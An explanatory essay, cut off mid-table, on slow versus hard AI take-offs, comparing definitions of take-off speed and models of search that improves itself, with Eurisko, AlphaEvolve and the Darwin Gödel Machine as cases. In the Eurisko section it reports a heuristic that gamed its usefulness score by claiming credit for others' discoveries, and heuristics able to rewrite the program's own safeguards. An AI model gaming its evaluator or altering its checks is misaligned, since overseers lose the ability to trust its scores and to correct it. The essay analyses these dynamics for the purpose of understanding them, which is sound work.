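# Slow and hard AI take-offs, and how to judge which one a development path makes more likely

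## The two scenarios and how their speed is measured

An AI take-off is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about whether it would last decades or days. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the end point is usually called superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.

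The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

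Good's argument gives no timescale. The second machine might take thirty years to build and the third another twenty-five, or the whole series might be finished in an afternoon. The argument also leaves open what the world looks like just before the first such machine starts up. Machines nearly as good may have been at work for a decade, or nothing may have come close.

### Two stories

A hypothetical company's main AI system improves software by search. Every night the system writes several thousand variants of a program. An automatic test, the evaluator, scores each variant, and the best ones become the starting material for the next night. In its first year the system cuts the company's electricity bill by 2 per cent. In its second it finds a quicker way to schedule deliveries. It can only get better at what a test can score, so engineers keep writing new tests, and a good test takes them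 months. By year six the system does a third of the company's programming, competitors have systems about as good, and two parliaments are debating what to do about them. The system overtakes the company's best employees in year eleven, though nobody can name the exact week, and is far ahead of them by around year twenty.

In another scenario, the hardware comes first. For fifteen years, companies have filled data centres with machines for video, simulation and modest AI tools, but no one has found software that reasons well about things in general. A team of nine people then uses a new method to train a model that forecasts shipping delays. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples or earn a good score. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions and do work. In the second week of inference,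 the team notices that the model can also prove theorems and write working code.

Running one copy of the model takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power ("compute") already in the world's data centres. Researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang. Over a weekend, the team rents enough compute to run forty thousand copies and sets them to work on the method that produced them. The responsible ministry asks for a briefing in week four. After five weeks, the newest version outperforms every person and every rival system at every task anyone has tried.

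The company's story is a slow take-off, which takes years or longer, with weaker systems changing the world first. The shipping team's story is a hard take-off, which takes minutes to months, with little warning from weaker systems. Slow take-offs are also called "soft", and hard ones "fast". Both stories are invented, but they are similar to positions people defend. In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the hard scenario, debated these positions on a chat server. The introduction to the transcript, *MIRI Conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, describes Christiano's soft take-off as a continuous ramp without huge jumps, in which economic growth is already wild by the time AGI appears. Yudkowsky's hard take-off is a phase change, nicknamed "FOOM".

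Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI that then helps to build the next, can occur in both scenarios, but its strength differs. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives an example of a weak loop. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. Its own staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, so they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast as the last one. If Google's products did most of its employees' thinking and errands, a 10 per cent improvement in those products would make the next round close to 10 per cent faster, and gains of that size compound. Bostrom uses "crossover" to mean the point after which a system's own work, rather than other people's work on it, drives most of its further improvement.

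### Clock time and economic time

Bostrom measured the speed of a take-off by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. A fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He judged a fast or moderate take-off more likely than a slow one, based on a simple growth equation, but the guide's author does not think the argument holds.

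It is hard to identify when a take-off starts and ends. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls both of Bostrom's end points slippery. She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use a weak definition of it, which makes the take-off they expect look longer than it would under a stricter one. Milestones that sound similar can also receive very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

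*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) measures the speed of a take-off by the growth of world output. On this test, a take-off is slow if a four-year interval in which output doubles ends before the first one-year interval in which it doubles begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now. Christiano expects this intermediate stage because he thinks that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that the worse version will already have large effects.

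Nearly all economic growth in the available estimates passes Christiano's test. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used estimates of gross world product back to prehistory to check whether each doubling in *n* years had followed an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or fewer. He found two exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years before that, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The early figures are sparse, but if they are roughly right, a take-off that failed the test would be the first such break in five thousand years, although one that passed could still be the most abrupt economic change in recorded history.

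Other measures combine calendar time with economic value or technological progress. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 per cent. This interval begins well before human level, so it includes years of partial automation that Bostrom's measure leaves out. Cotra prefers to look at physical technology. She imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On what she describes as the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for months while physical technology barely moves, and then delivers centuries of invention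 within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the cycle of self-improvement also has to include factories and chip plants, which makes it more gradual. Even on her slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

### One history, two verdicts

The following figures are invented. They describe a world economy that AI speeds up over ten years.

| Year | Growth in world output | Output at year's end (end of 2026 = 100) |
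|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 104 |
| 2028 | 5% | 109 |
| 2029 | 7% | 117 |
| 2030 | 10% | 129 |
| 2031 | 14% | 147 |
| 2032 | 19% | 174 |
| 2033 | 26% | 220 |
| 2034 | 38% | 303 |
| 2035 | 60% | 485 |
| 2036 | 110% | 1,019 |

Output more than doubles over the four years from 2031 to 2034, rising from 129 to 303. The first twelve months in which it doubles don't begin until late 2035, so the take-off is slow by Christiano's definition. The eight-and-two version gives the same result, at least in calendar years, because output has already more than doubled by the end of 2033, before the first two-year doubling in 2034 and 2035.

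If AI reaches human level in March 2035 and is far beyond it by November, the transition takes eight months, which Bostrom classes as "moderate". If it takes nine days in March instead, he classes it as "fast". Christiano's classification does not change, because the four-year doubling was complete before human-level AI existed. In the nine-day case, an observer who watched only the AI laboratories would have nine days to react, while one who watched the growth figures would have had several years' notice that something very large was under way, though not of the exact day.

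The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not, and argues that AI may progress for a long time before the first part is big enough to show in the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI part starts at 0.1 and quadruples every year without a jump, while the rest starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year. After four years total output has risen by only 38 per cent. It then grows by 58 per cent in the fifth year and 142 per cent in the sixth. The first one-year doubling begins about halfway through the fifth year, when output is only 1.66 times what it was four years earlier. This therefore counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even though the AI part had grown at a constant rate for years and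 anyone who looked at it directly could have seen that growth.

Economic growth statistics are a poor way to detect advances in AI that has not yet spread through the economy, while timing laboratory progress from human-level AI onward leaves out everything that happened before that point. Someone judging a development path needs both measures, and should ask which one a forecaster is using before agreeing or disagreeing.

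### Speed, smoothness, date and the number of players

The word "slow" causes much of the confusion. Christiano's slow take-off could be over in a few years, but many readers take "slow" to mean generations. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon complains that people have for years used the word to mean "smooth", and that policymakers will think it means AI is a long way off. He prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

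A take-off is smooth, or continuous, if capability rises in small, predictable steps rather than in jumps. Smoothness does not determine speed. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, makes the point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous at every millimetre but too steep to ski. He was describing Davidson's model, which has no jump but goes from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs to AI that can do all of them in about three years, and reaches significantly superhuman AI within one more year. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, give a reason why a smooth path can steepen so much. Once a laboratory has trained AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce a hundred-thousandfold, and if those workers do AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Progress can also be slow after a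 jump. For example, a lucky discovery might take AI to human level overnight, and the next stage might then need twenty years of experiments.

The date AGI arrives is a separate question from the speed of take-off. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very early but also expect a very long wait before it transforms anything. Smooth paths may even finish sooner. Raemon weakly expects this, because on a smooth path each generation of AI helps develop the next, while on a sharp path nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Christiano made a related point in his essay, writing that a slower take-off means a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky, in a passage-by-passage response, called that phrasing disingenuous. The complaint is understandable, since "sooner" describes the years before superintelligence and "slower" describes the approach to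 it, and a hasty reader will confuse the two. But it doesn't refute the underlying claim that if weaker systems are useful, their effects come early.

Take-off scenarios also differ in how many participants they involve. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, traces the traditional hard take-off to Yudkowsky's picture of a single intelligence that quickly pulls ahead, as opposed to a whole population of AIs coming into existence. That picture combines a claim about duration with one about who takes part. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki table of the main positions, helps to separate the two. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the world changes little beforehand, capability jumps, and one project wins outright. In Christiano's and the economist Robin Hanson's scenarios, the world changes greatly beforehand, and there is no jump and no single winner. Kokotajlo's scenario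 also has great changes and no jump, but it has a single winner, because a project might turn a small lead into a large one without a sudden leap in the technology. A take-off with many participants can also be quick if all of them improve quickly and copy from one another.

### Why the speed matters

A slow take-off would give people more time to respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, give three reasons to expect a better outcome from it. First, safety research is limited today because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. If researchers could work for some years with the dangerous kind of system in front of them, their work might become several times more valuable. Second, more people would become concerned as the issue came to seem imminent, and the extra effort might amount to hundreds of times all the work done before. Third, competitors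 would have time to catch up, which would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one and make the outcome depend less on a single system's good behaviour. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure, however, whether having many powerful parties is good overall.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people who can influence the direction of AI should push towards a slow take-off. They think researchers who do technical safety work now should mostly prepare for a fast one, because in that case little other work will exist and theirs will count for more. These conclusions are compatible because a researcher can take the speed as given, while someone choosing a direction for the field helps to set it. They illustrate the difference with AI modelled closely on the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand, which is a reason to avoid it if a fast take-off is coming anyway. But being hard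 to understand might also make it harder for the system to redesign itself, which would make a fast take-off less likely and could be a reason to prefer this kind of AI.

Their estimates of "several times" and "hundreds of times" are guesses. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a slow take-off is more likely to end well overall but is not safer in every respect. Several very capable systems may be at work at once, and if some of them pursue goals that nobody intended, the well-behaved ones have to be able to withstand them. A few years of warning also help little if governments and companies do not use them.

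### Four questions for any path

The search company and the shipping team differ in four ways. We can assess any real development path on each of them long before anyone can time a take-off.

The two scenarios differ in how improvements are found. The company's system depended on tests that people had to write, so it improved at the pace people wrote them. Copies of the shipping model could determine what to try next without human help.

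Improvements differ in how much they speed up later ones. A better method of training AI may speed up every improvement that follows, whereas a lower electricity bill does almost nothing to speed up the search for the next saving. Sarma and colleagues therefore name the degree to which AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

The speed of a take-off depends partly on how much hardware is already available. The shipping team could run forty thousand copies within a weekend because other people had already built the data centres. If each copy had needed a new building, the same discovery would have spread only as fast as those buildings could be constructed.

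The two scenarios differ in whether weaker systems come first. The company's neighbours, rivals and regulators had lived with weaker systems for ten years before any system matched a person, while the shipping team's ministry had never seen a weaker system.

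## How a system that improves by search grows

The search company's system repeatedly proposes a change, tests it, and keeps it if it scores better. This doesn't require an explanation of why a change works. Evolution works in much the same way, with survival and reproduction as the test. In modern search systems, a language model often proposes the changes, but the process is the same.

### What slows the loop

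The better a system's proposals are, the fewer tests it needs for each gain. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program that designed microchip components, among other things, and reports that about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. Lenat thought the task would have been hopeless for the computers of the 1980s if the rate had been one in a billion, and that nobody would have needed an AI program if it had been one in five.

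Each test also takes time. A computer that scores a short program in one second can test 86,400 a day, while a clinical trial of a new drug takes years. Extra machines or laboratories let more tests run at once, but they don't help when the next proposal depends on the result of the last test.

The evaluator may be faulty. A search keeps whatever scores well, so it will keep a change that benefits from a mistake in the evaluator as readily as a real improvement. If the company scores delivery schedules only by minutes on the road, the winning schedule may leave out the most distant customers.

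A search that accepts only improvements can also get stuck at a local optimum, a version that beats everything close to it although something much better exists further away. For example, swapping any two stops on a delivery route might make it longer, even though a route from a different depot would take half the time. The search never reaches the better plan because every step towards it scores worse than the current plan.

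Even with good proposals and a sound test, a search usually finds common improvements before rare ones, so those that remain are harder to find.

Suppose one candidate in 100 is an improvement at first, and the chance halves after each success. The first success takes 100 trials on average, the second 200 and the third 400. On average, *n* successes take 100 × (2ⁿ − 1) trials in total, which comes to 102,300 for ten successes and about 105 million for twenty. Doubling the speed of the search therefore yields roughly one more success in the same time. If the company gets ten successes in its first year, it would have needed about a thousand times as much computing power to get twenty in that year.

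### When each success speeds up the search

So far, the search runs at the same speed however much it has found. Suppose instead that each success multiplies its speed by *g*. Each success still needs twice as many trials as the last, but the system runs them *g* times as fast, so each wait is 2/*g* times as long as the one before. The table starts from 100 trials a day, so the first wait is one day.

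| *g* | Time for ten successes | Time for twenty successes | Each wait compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 years | about 2,900 years | twice as long |
| 1.5 | 50 days | 2.6 years | a third longer |
| 2 | 10 days | 20 days | the same |
| 3 | 2.95 days | 3.00 days | a third shorter |

Successes come more and more slowly if *g* is below 2, at a steady pace if it is 2, and faster and faster if it is above 2. If *g* is 3, the waits never total more than three days, however many successes there are. No real system could keep this up, because the twentieth success alone would need 52 million trials in 39 seconds. Long before then, the system would run short of machines or reach the shortest time in which a test can run.

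The threshold is 2 because the chance of success halves after each success. If it fell by a tenth instead, any *g* above about 1.11 would produce acceleration. Judging a real system therefore requires estimating both how quickly its improvements get rarer and how much each one speeds up the search.

*g* may also change over time. Suppose it is 3 for the first ten successes and then drops to 1, because the system has run out of ways to search faster. The first ten successes take three days, the next ten take 18 days, and the ten after that take about 50 years. The system would have seventeen successes by the end of the first week, which an observer could easily mistake for the start of a hard take-off.

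*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a similar threshold using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky uses *k* for the return an AI gets from putting its intelligence into improving itself. In the worked example, *g*/2 plays roughly the same role.

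Yudkowsky calls the case below 1 an "intelligence fizzle", where *w* units of work yield only log(*w*) units of improvement, and reinvesting them yields log(*w* + log(*w*)). A million units of work first yield 13.8 units, and reinvesting those raises the next yield by only about 0.00001. He expects something closer to the explosive case, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He takes this as a sign that gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder. He admits that this is a gross simplification, and it concerns a search that took millions of years.

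### The argument from chess

A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) examines the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64 per cent of the time.

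Designing better machines may be like this too, in which case a machine's skill as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches roughly *T* log *T* after time *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. A machine with an intelligence of one million improves only twice as fast as a machine with an intelligence of one thousand. The post's author finds such diminishing returns very plausible, based on complexity theory, but accepts that nobody can be sure, and so concludes only that Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion unquestionable.

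One problem with using chess this way is that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Linear growth in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It isn't obvious whether Elo or the odds are the better guide to skill at designing machines.

The more serious problem is that chess programs don't build their successors. Their record shows what people gained by putting more resources into chess, which corresponds to the worked example with *g* at 1. In that example, too, each further success takes twice as many trials, so the returns are logarithmic, yet the search still accelerates if *g* is above 2. The *T* log *T* result also assumes that each round of design adds an amount to the machine's intelligence instead of multiplying its ability to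 find the next improvement, and chess ratings provide no evidence for or against that assumption.

### Plateaus and jumps

These formulas leave out local optima, and a search that escapes from one can improve very suddenly. niplav's *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* simulates this on a grid where each point stands for an algorithm and has a number for its intelligence. The numbers come from a method for generating artificial mountain ranges, so the grid has peaks and valleys.

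The simulated AI starts at a random point. At each step, its resources grow by 0.1 per cent to represent ordinary economic or hardware growth. It then does some hill-climbing, moving to the best adjacent point if that is higher than its own. Finally, it searches a whole block of points around it by brute force and moves to the highest. The size of the block depends on the AI's current intelligence, so a better algorithm can search further for its replacement.

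niplav ran the model 14 times, on grids with one to eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. Intelligence jumped at least once after the first step in nine of the runs. Four of these had one jump, four had two and one had three, though niplav thinks one of the runs with two jumps is probably invalid. In one case the second jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent. Another run went from 11 to 247 in its first four readings, and then crept up to 247.2, 247.5 and 247.7.

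This pattern occurs because an AI on a local peak grows only as fast as its resources until the block it searches is wide enough to include a higher peak. It then moves there at once, and its new intelligence widens the block again. Resources grow smoothly throughout, so a smooth supply of hardware does not guarantee smooth progress. The jumps end when the AI reaches the highest point on the grid, after which only the growth of 0.1 per cent per step remains.

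The model doesn't show how often real AI development would behave like this, because niplav ran each setting only once and nobody knows what the landscape of possible algorithms looks like. In the model, most points have fairly similar values, while niplav expects most real algorithms to be useless and a few to be extremely good. Larger grids seemed to produce later and bigger jumps, but 14 runs are too few to establish that. niplav later commented that he no longer endorsed the post very much.

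### How much better guesses can help

A more intelligent system might also search faster because it guesses better which candidates are worth testing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates a limit to this advantage. In his model a searcher picks the best available candidate a fraction *β* of the time and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *p* of the candidates are improvements, the chance that a test succeeds is

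*β* + (1 − *β*)*p*.

If one searcher has a *β* of 0.9 and another has a *β* of 0.1, the better searcher is only 1.7 times as fast when half of all candidates are improvements. It is 8.3 times as fast when one in 100 is an improvement, and its advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, as improvements become rarer still. Luuk concludes that the ratio of the two *β* values caps the benefit of higher intelligence, however difficult the task.

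He also ran simulations in which searchers worked through 100 linked hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. In a "digital" setting, each test took one unit of time, and there were nine worthless hypotheses for every real one. The weaker searcher needed 90 units on average and the stronger one 10.5. In a "physical" setting, where each test took 100 units, the weaker searcher needed 8,753 and the stronger one 979. Even a searcher that always picked the best candidate needed 902, because it still had to wait for the useful tests to finish.

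Luuk made ten important tests in the digital setting twenty times slower to represent steps that require official approval. This reduced the stronger searcher's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. That searcher already wasted little time on bad guesses, so it now spent nearly all of its time waiting for approval.

The cap of 9 depends heavily on how good the weaker searcher is. With a *β* of 0.1, it finds the best candidate one time in ten no matter how rare good candidates are, so it never needs more than ten tests per success on average. The searcher in the worked example picks at random, so its *β* is zero. Compared with that searcher, a perfect picker is faster by a factor of 1/*p*, which rises with difficulty, from 100 for the first success to 52 million for the twentieth. Human researchers are better than random, but they presumably guess right less often on harder problems, which Luuk's formula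 doesn't account for.

Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's strongest assumption. Better instruments could make later tests much faster, and he accepts that the simulation ignores this. He replies that somebody first has to build and check the instruments at the old speed. That would delay the gain but not prevent it.

The tests in the model also give only a yes or a no. Luuk argues that richer results would save no more than a constant factor, but an experiment that settles five hypotheses at once could still require fewer tests than his minimum of one per success. The searchers choose from a fixed list, so even the best of them can't propose a hypothesis that isn't on it.

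For take-off speed, the model's most important assumption is that *β* and the test time stay the same throughout each run. Confirming one hypothesis can open up others, which Luuk describes as self-improvement in miniature, but no discovery makes a searcher guess better or test faster, so in this respect the model keeps *g* at 1. It therefore can't show that self-improvement would be slow. The model does give good reason to think that better judgement alone can't make a project fast if its essential experiments take months. Luuk agrees that this argument is weakest for software, where a test may take seconds.

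### Eurisko, a search that could change itself

In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could work on its own search methods. It grew out of his earlier program AM, short for Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. By altering and combining concepts, it arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it began to find fewer good concepts and produced ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

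Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, and they worked less well in the new fields that AM reached. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its failure to find powerful heuristics for those fields. Lenat also came to think that AM's early success owed much to its programming language, Lisp, which is closely related to mathematics. A small change to a two-line Lisp definition often produced another meaningful concept, but once the definitions had grown to half a page, most changes produced nonsense. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalls that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

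Lenat began work on the successor, Eurisko, in 1976. It treated heuristics as concepts like any others, so it could alter and test them too. At first the results were terrible, because each heuristic contained large blocks of code and almost any change broke it. Over six years, Lenat divided the heuristics into small labelled parts, later with some help from the program. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics began to appear.

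Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981 at the national championship of Traveller, a space-war game with hundreds of pages of rules. After about 10,000 simulated battles, it designed a fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships, which won easily. Eurisko won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat checked the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent.

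Many of Eurisko's winning ideas exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. This was good play, since the aim was to win the game, but Lenat accepted that little of it would apply to a real navy.

Eurisko also found loopholes in its own evaluator. One of its first new heuristics quickly reached a nearly perfect score for usefulness. Lenat found that it waited for valuable discoveries and then added its name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to build because the heuristics could change any code in the program, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually made a small section of code impossible for the rest of the program to modify. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled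 its overall operation, but every attempt produced bugs.

Eurisko's discoveries in mathematics did little to speed up its search. In about 500 hours it examined a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of them was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. In terms of the worked example, *g* was too low, and people had to redesign the program repeatedly to keep it going.

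Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, blamed Eurisko's stall on a lack of knowledge. He argued that most learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows, so a program with little knowledge learns slowly. Eurisko contained about ten thousand pieces of knowledge, a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Lenat therefore turned to Cyc, a project to enter tens of millions of pieces of common knowledge by hand. He expected the system to learn mostly by itself after that. If he was right about the cause, a search that starts with far more knowledge could have a much higher *g*. Today's language models start with far more, so Eurisko's failure is only weak evidence that they would stall similarly.

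### Finding a much better way to search

The main exception to slow growth is a search that finds a much better way to search. Eurisko came close to this in a simulation of evolving animals. When mutations were random, the animals hardly improved. Eurisko then found heuristics for which changes go well together, so that an animal with thicker fur, for instance, would also get more fat and smaller ears in the same generation. After that, the animals improved rapidly.

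*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, describes Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 possible structures. Adding rules about how atoms bond, rules for reading one type of laboratory measurement and basic chemical principles cut the number about 40-fold, to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another type of measurement, cut it about a million-fold, to one.

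Dendral's builders got these rules from expert chemists, not from the program itself, and the last step also needed extra measurements. But Dendral shows how large the gain from a better method can be. In the worked example, a search that became 43 million times faster could achieve about 25 more successes in the same time.

That might not start a lasting acceleration. If improvements kept getting rarer and the system found no second breakthrough, it would get through those 25 successes quickly and then slow down again. The acceleration would last only if the new method made improvements common again or helped the system find further methods of the same kind. Before the first breakthrough, the system's results could look just like those of a search that was running out of improvements to find.

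## What search-based systems have gained, and at what cost

Eurisko's record is easy to judge because Lenat wrote down how many concepts it tried, how many were good, and how much of the work he did himself. To judge a modern search system, a reader likewise needs to know what it proposes, what tests the proposals, how many it tried, what the search cost to run, where the gains flattened, and whether the result made the next search better. The last of these corresponds to *g* in the worked example, and a search can produce impressive results for years with a *g* of 1.

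In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a small experiment in which an AI agent edited the code that trains a small language model. An agent is a language model that can run programs and work through many steps by itself. After each edit, it trained the small model briefly, measured how well that model predicted new text, and kept the edit if the score improved. By Karpathy's account, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11 per cent saving on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. But the agent ran on a large commercial model that the experiment did not change, so the improvements it found did not make it better at finding more.

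### What exact tests make possible

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies the same loop to much harder problems. Gemini models receive earlier programs with their scores and write changes to the code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A database stores the scored programs for later rounds, and the user normally has to supply the evaluator.

Search-based systems now need far fewer tries. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small language models, needed millions of samples, and could only handle tests that took less than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. It also saves computing by giving each candidate easy tests first and dropping those that do badly. The comparison is rough because the two systems worked on different problems, but it fits Lenat's point that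 a system with better proposals needs to test fewer of them.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. Many of its other improvements were small. It fitted 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, and lowered a bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. People had worked on these problems for decades, and many of the known answers are probably the best possible.

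The gains can be much larger on problems that have had less prior work. In November 2026, Google published a search for quantum algorithms (step-by-step instructions for a quantum computer) that need fewer computing resources. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) describes how several teams of Gemini 4 agents worked on each problem and met every four hours in a virtual conference to compare ideas. Today's quantum computers are too small to run the algorithms, so the agents had to prove each result mathematically, and a program called Lean checked the proofs line by line. According to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026), the improvements ranged from 2.49 to 290 times, depending on the task.

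For most tasks, "cost" meant the number of error-corrected quantum bits multiplied by the number of times the algorithm used one especially demanding operation. For a simulation of nuclear fusion, this figure fell by a factor of 11.8. The simulation's memory fell only from 5,650 quantum bits to 4,338, so about nine-tenths of the demanding operations must have been removed. Infobae reports that these figures were still falling when the experiment ended, so the run does not show where the gains would have flattened. The figures are Google's own, and the researchers give credit to their knowledge of quantum algorithms and to the way they organised the teams. The result can't speed up Gemini, which doesn't run on quantum computers.

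Outsiders can copy the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same principle, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models that anyone can download. If a take-off depended on this kind of search alone, one company would struggle to keep the technique to itself, though it could still have more computing power or a better model.

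### How much comes back to the search

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini, so here the search does improve something it depends on. In the best-known result, AlphaEvolve made a kernel, a small program that chips run over and over during training, 23 per cent faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

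If every success cut training time by 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 successes. In the worked example, this corresponds to a *g* of about 1.01, so progress accelerates only if each success makes the next one less than 1 per cent harder to find. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months.

Training time isn't the only limit on progress. The paper reports that AlphaEvolve cut tuning a kernel from several months of engineering to days, while Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, gives the old figure as weeks. Either way, this step became several times faster, which matters more than the 1 per cent saving in training time if engineers' time holds up the next model. AlphaEvolve also works better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. Its largest possible source of acceleration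 is therefore a much better Gemini, and a 1 per cent saving contributes very little to that.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how quickly the proposer can improve by giving a model the code for training a small AI model and asking for a faster version. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, or from about 1.6 doublings to 5.7 in eleven months.

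This is good evidence that newer models are far better at improving training code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its main models 52 times as fast. Code that specialists have tuned for years, like Google's kernel, has much less room for improvement than the code in a test. The rise also took place across successive models, which Anthropic built with its own staff and computers, and not within one search that built on its own results. A single task can't show how much this skill speeds up the development of the next model, because that depends on the whole company.

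### An agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a search that improves the system running it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent examined records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed one improvement and rewrote its own code. The new version then attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, followed by 50 more if it passed and another 140 if it was among the best. An archive kept every version that could still edit code, and later rounds could start from any of them.

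The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. They also ran versions with one part removed and repeated the experiment on Polyglot, a set of tasks in six programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
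|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% | – |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50% | 38% | about $22,000 |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% | about $10,000 |
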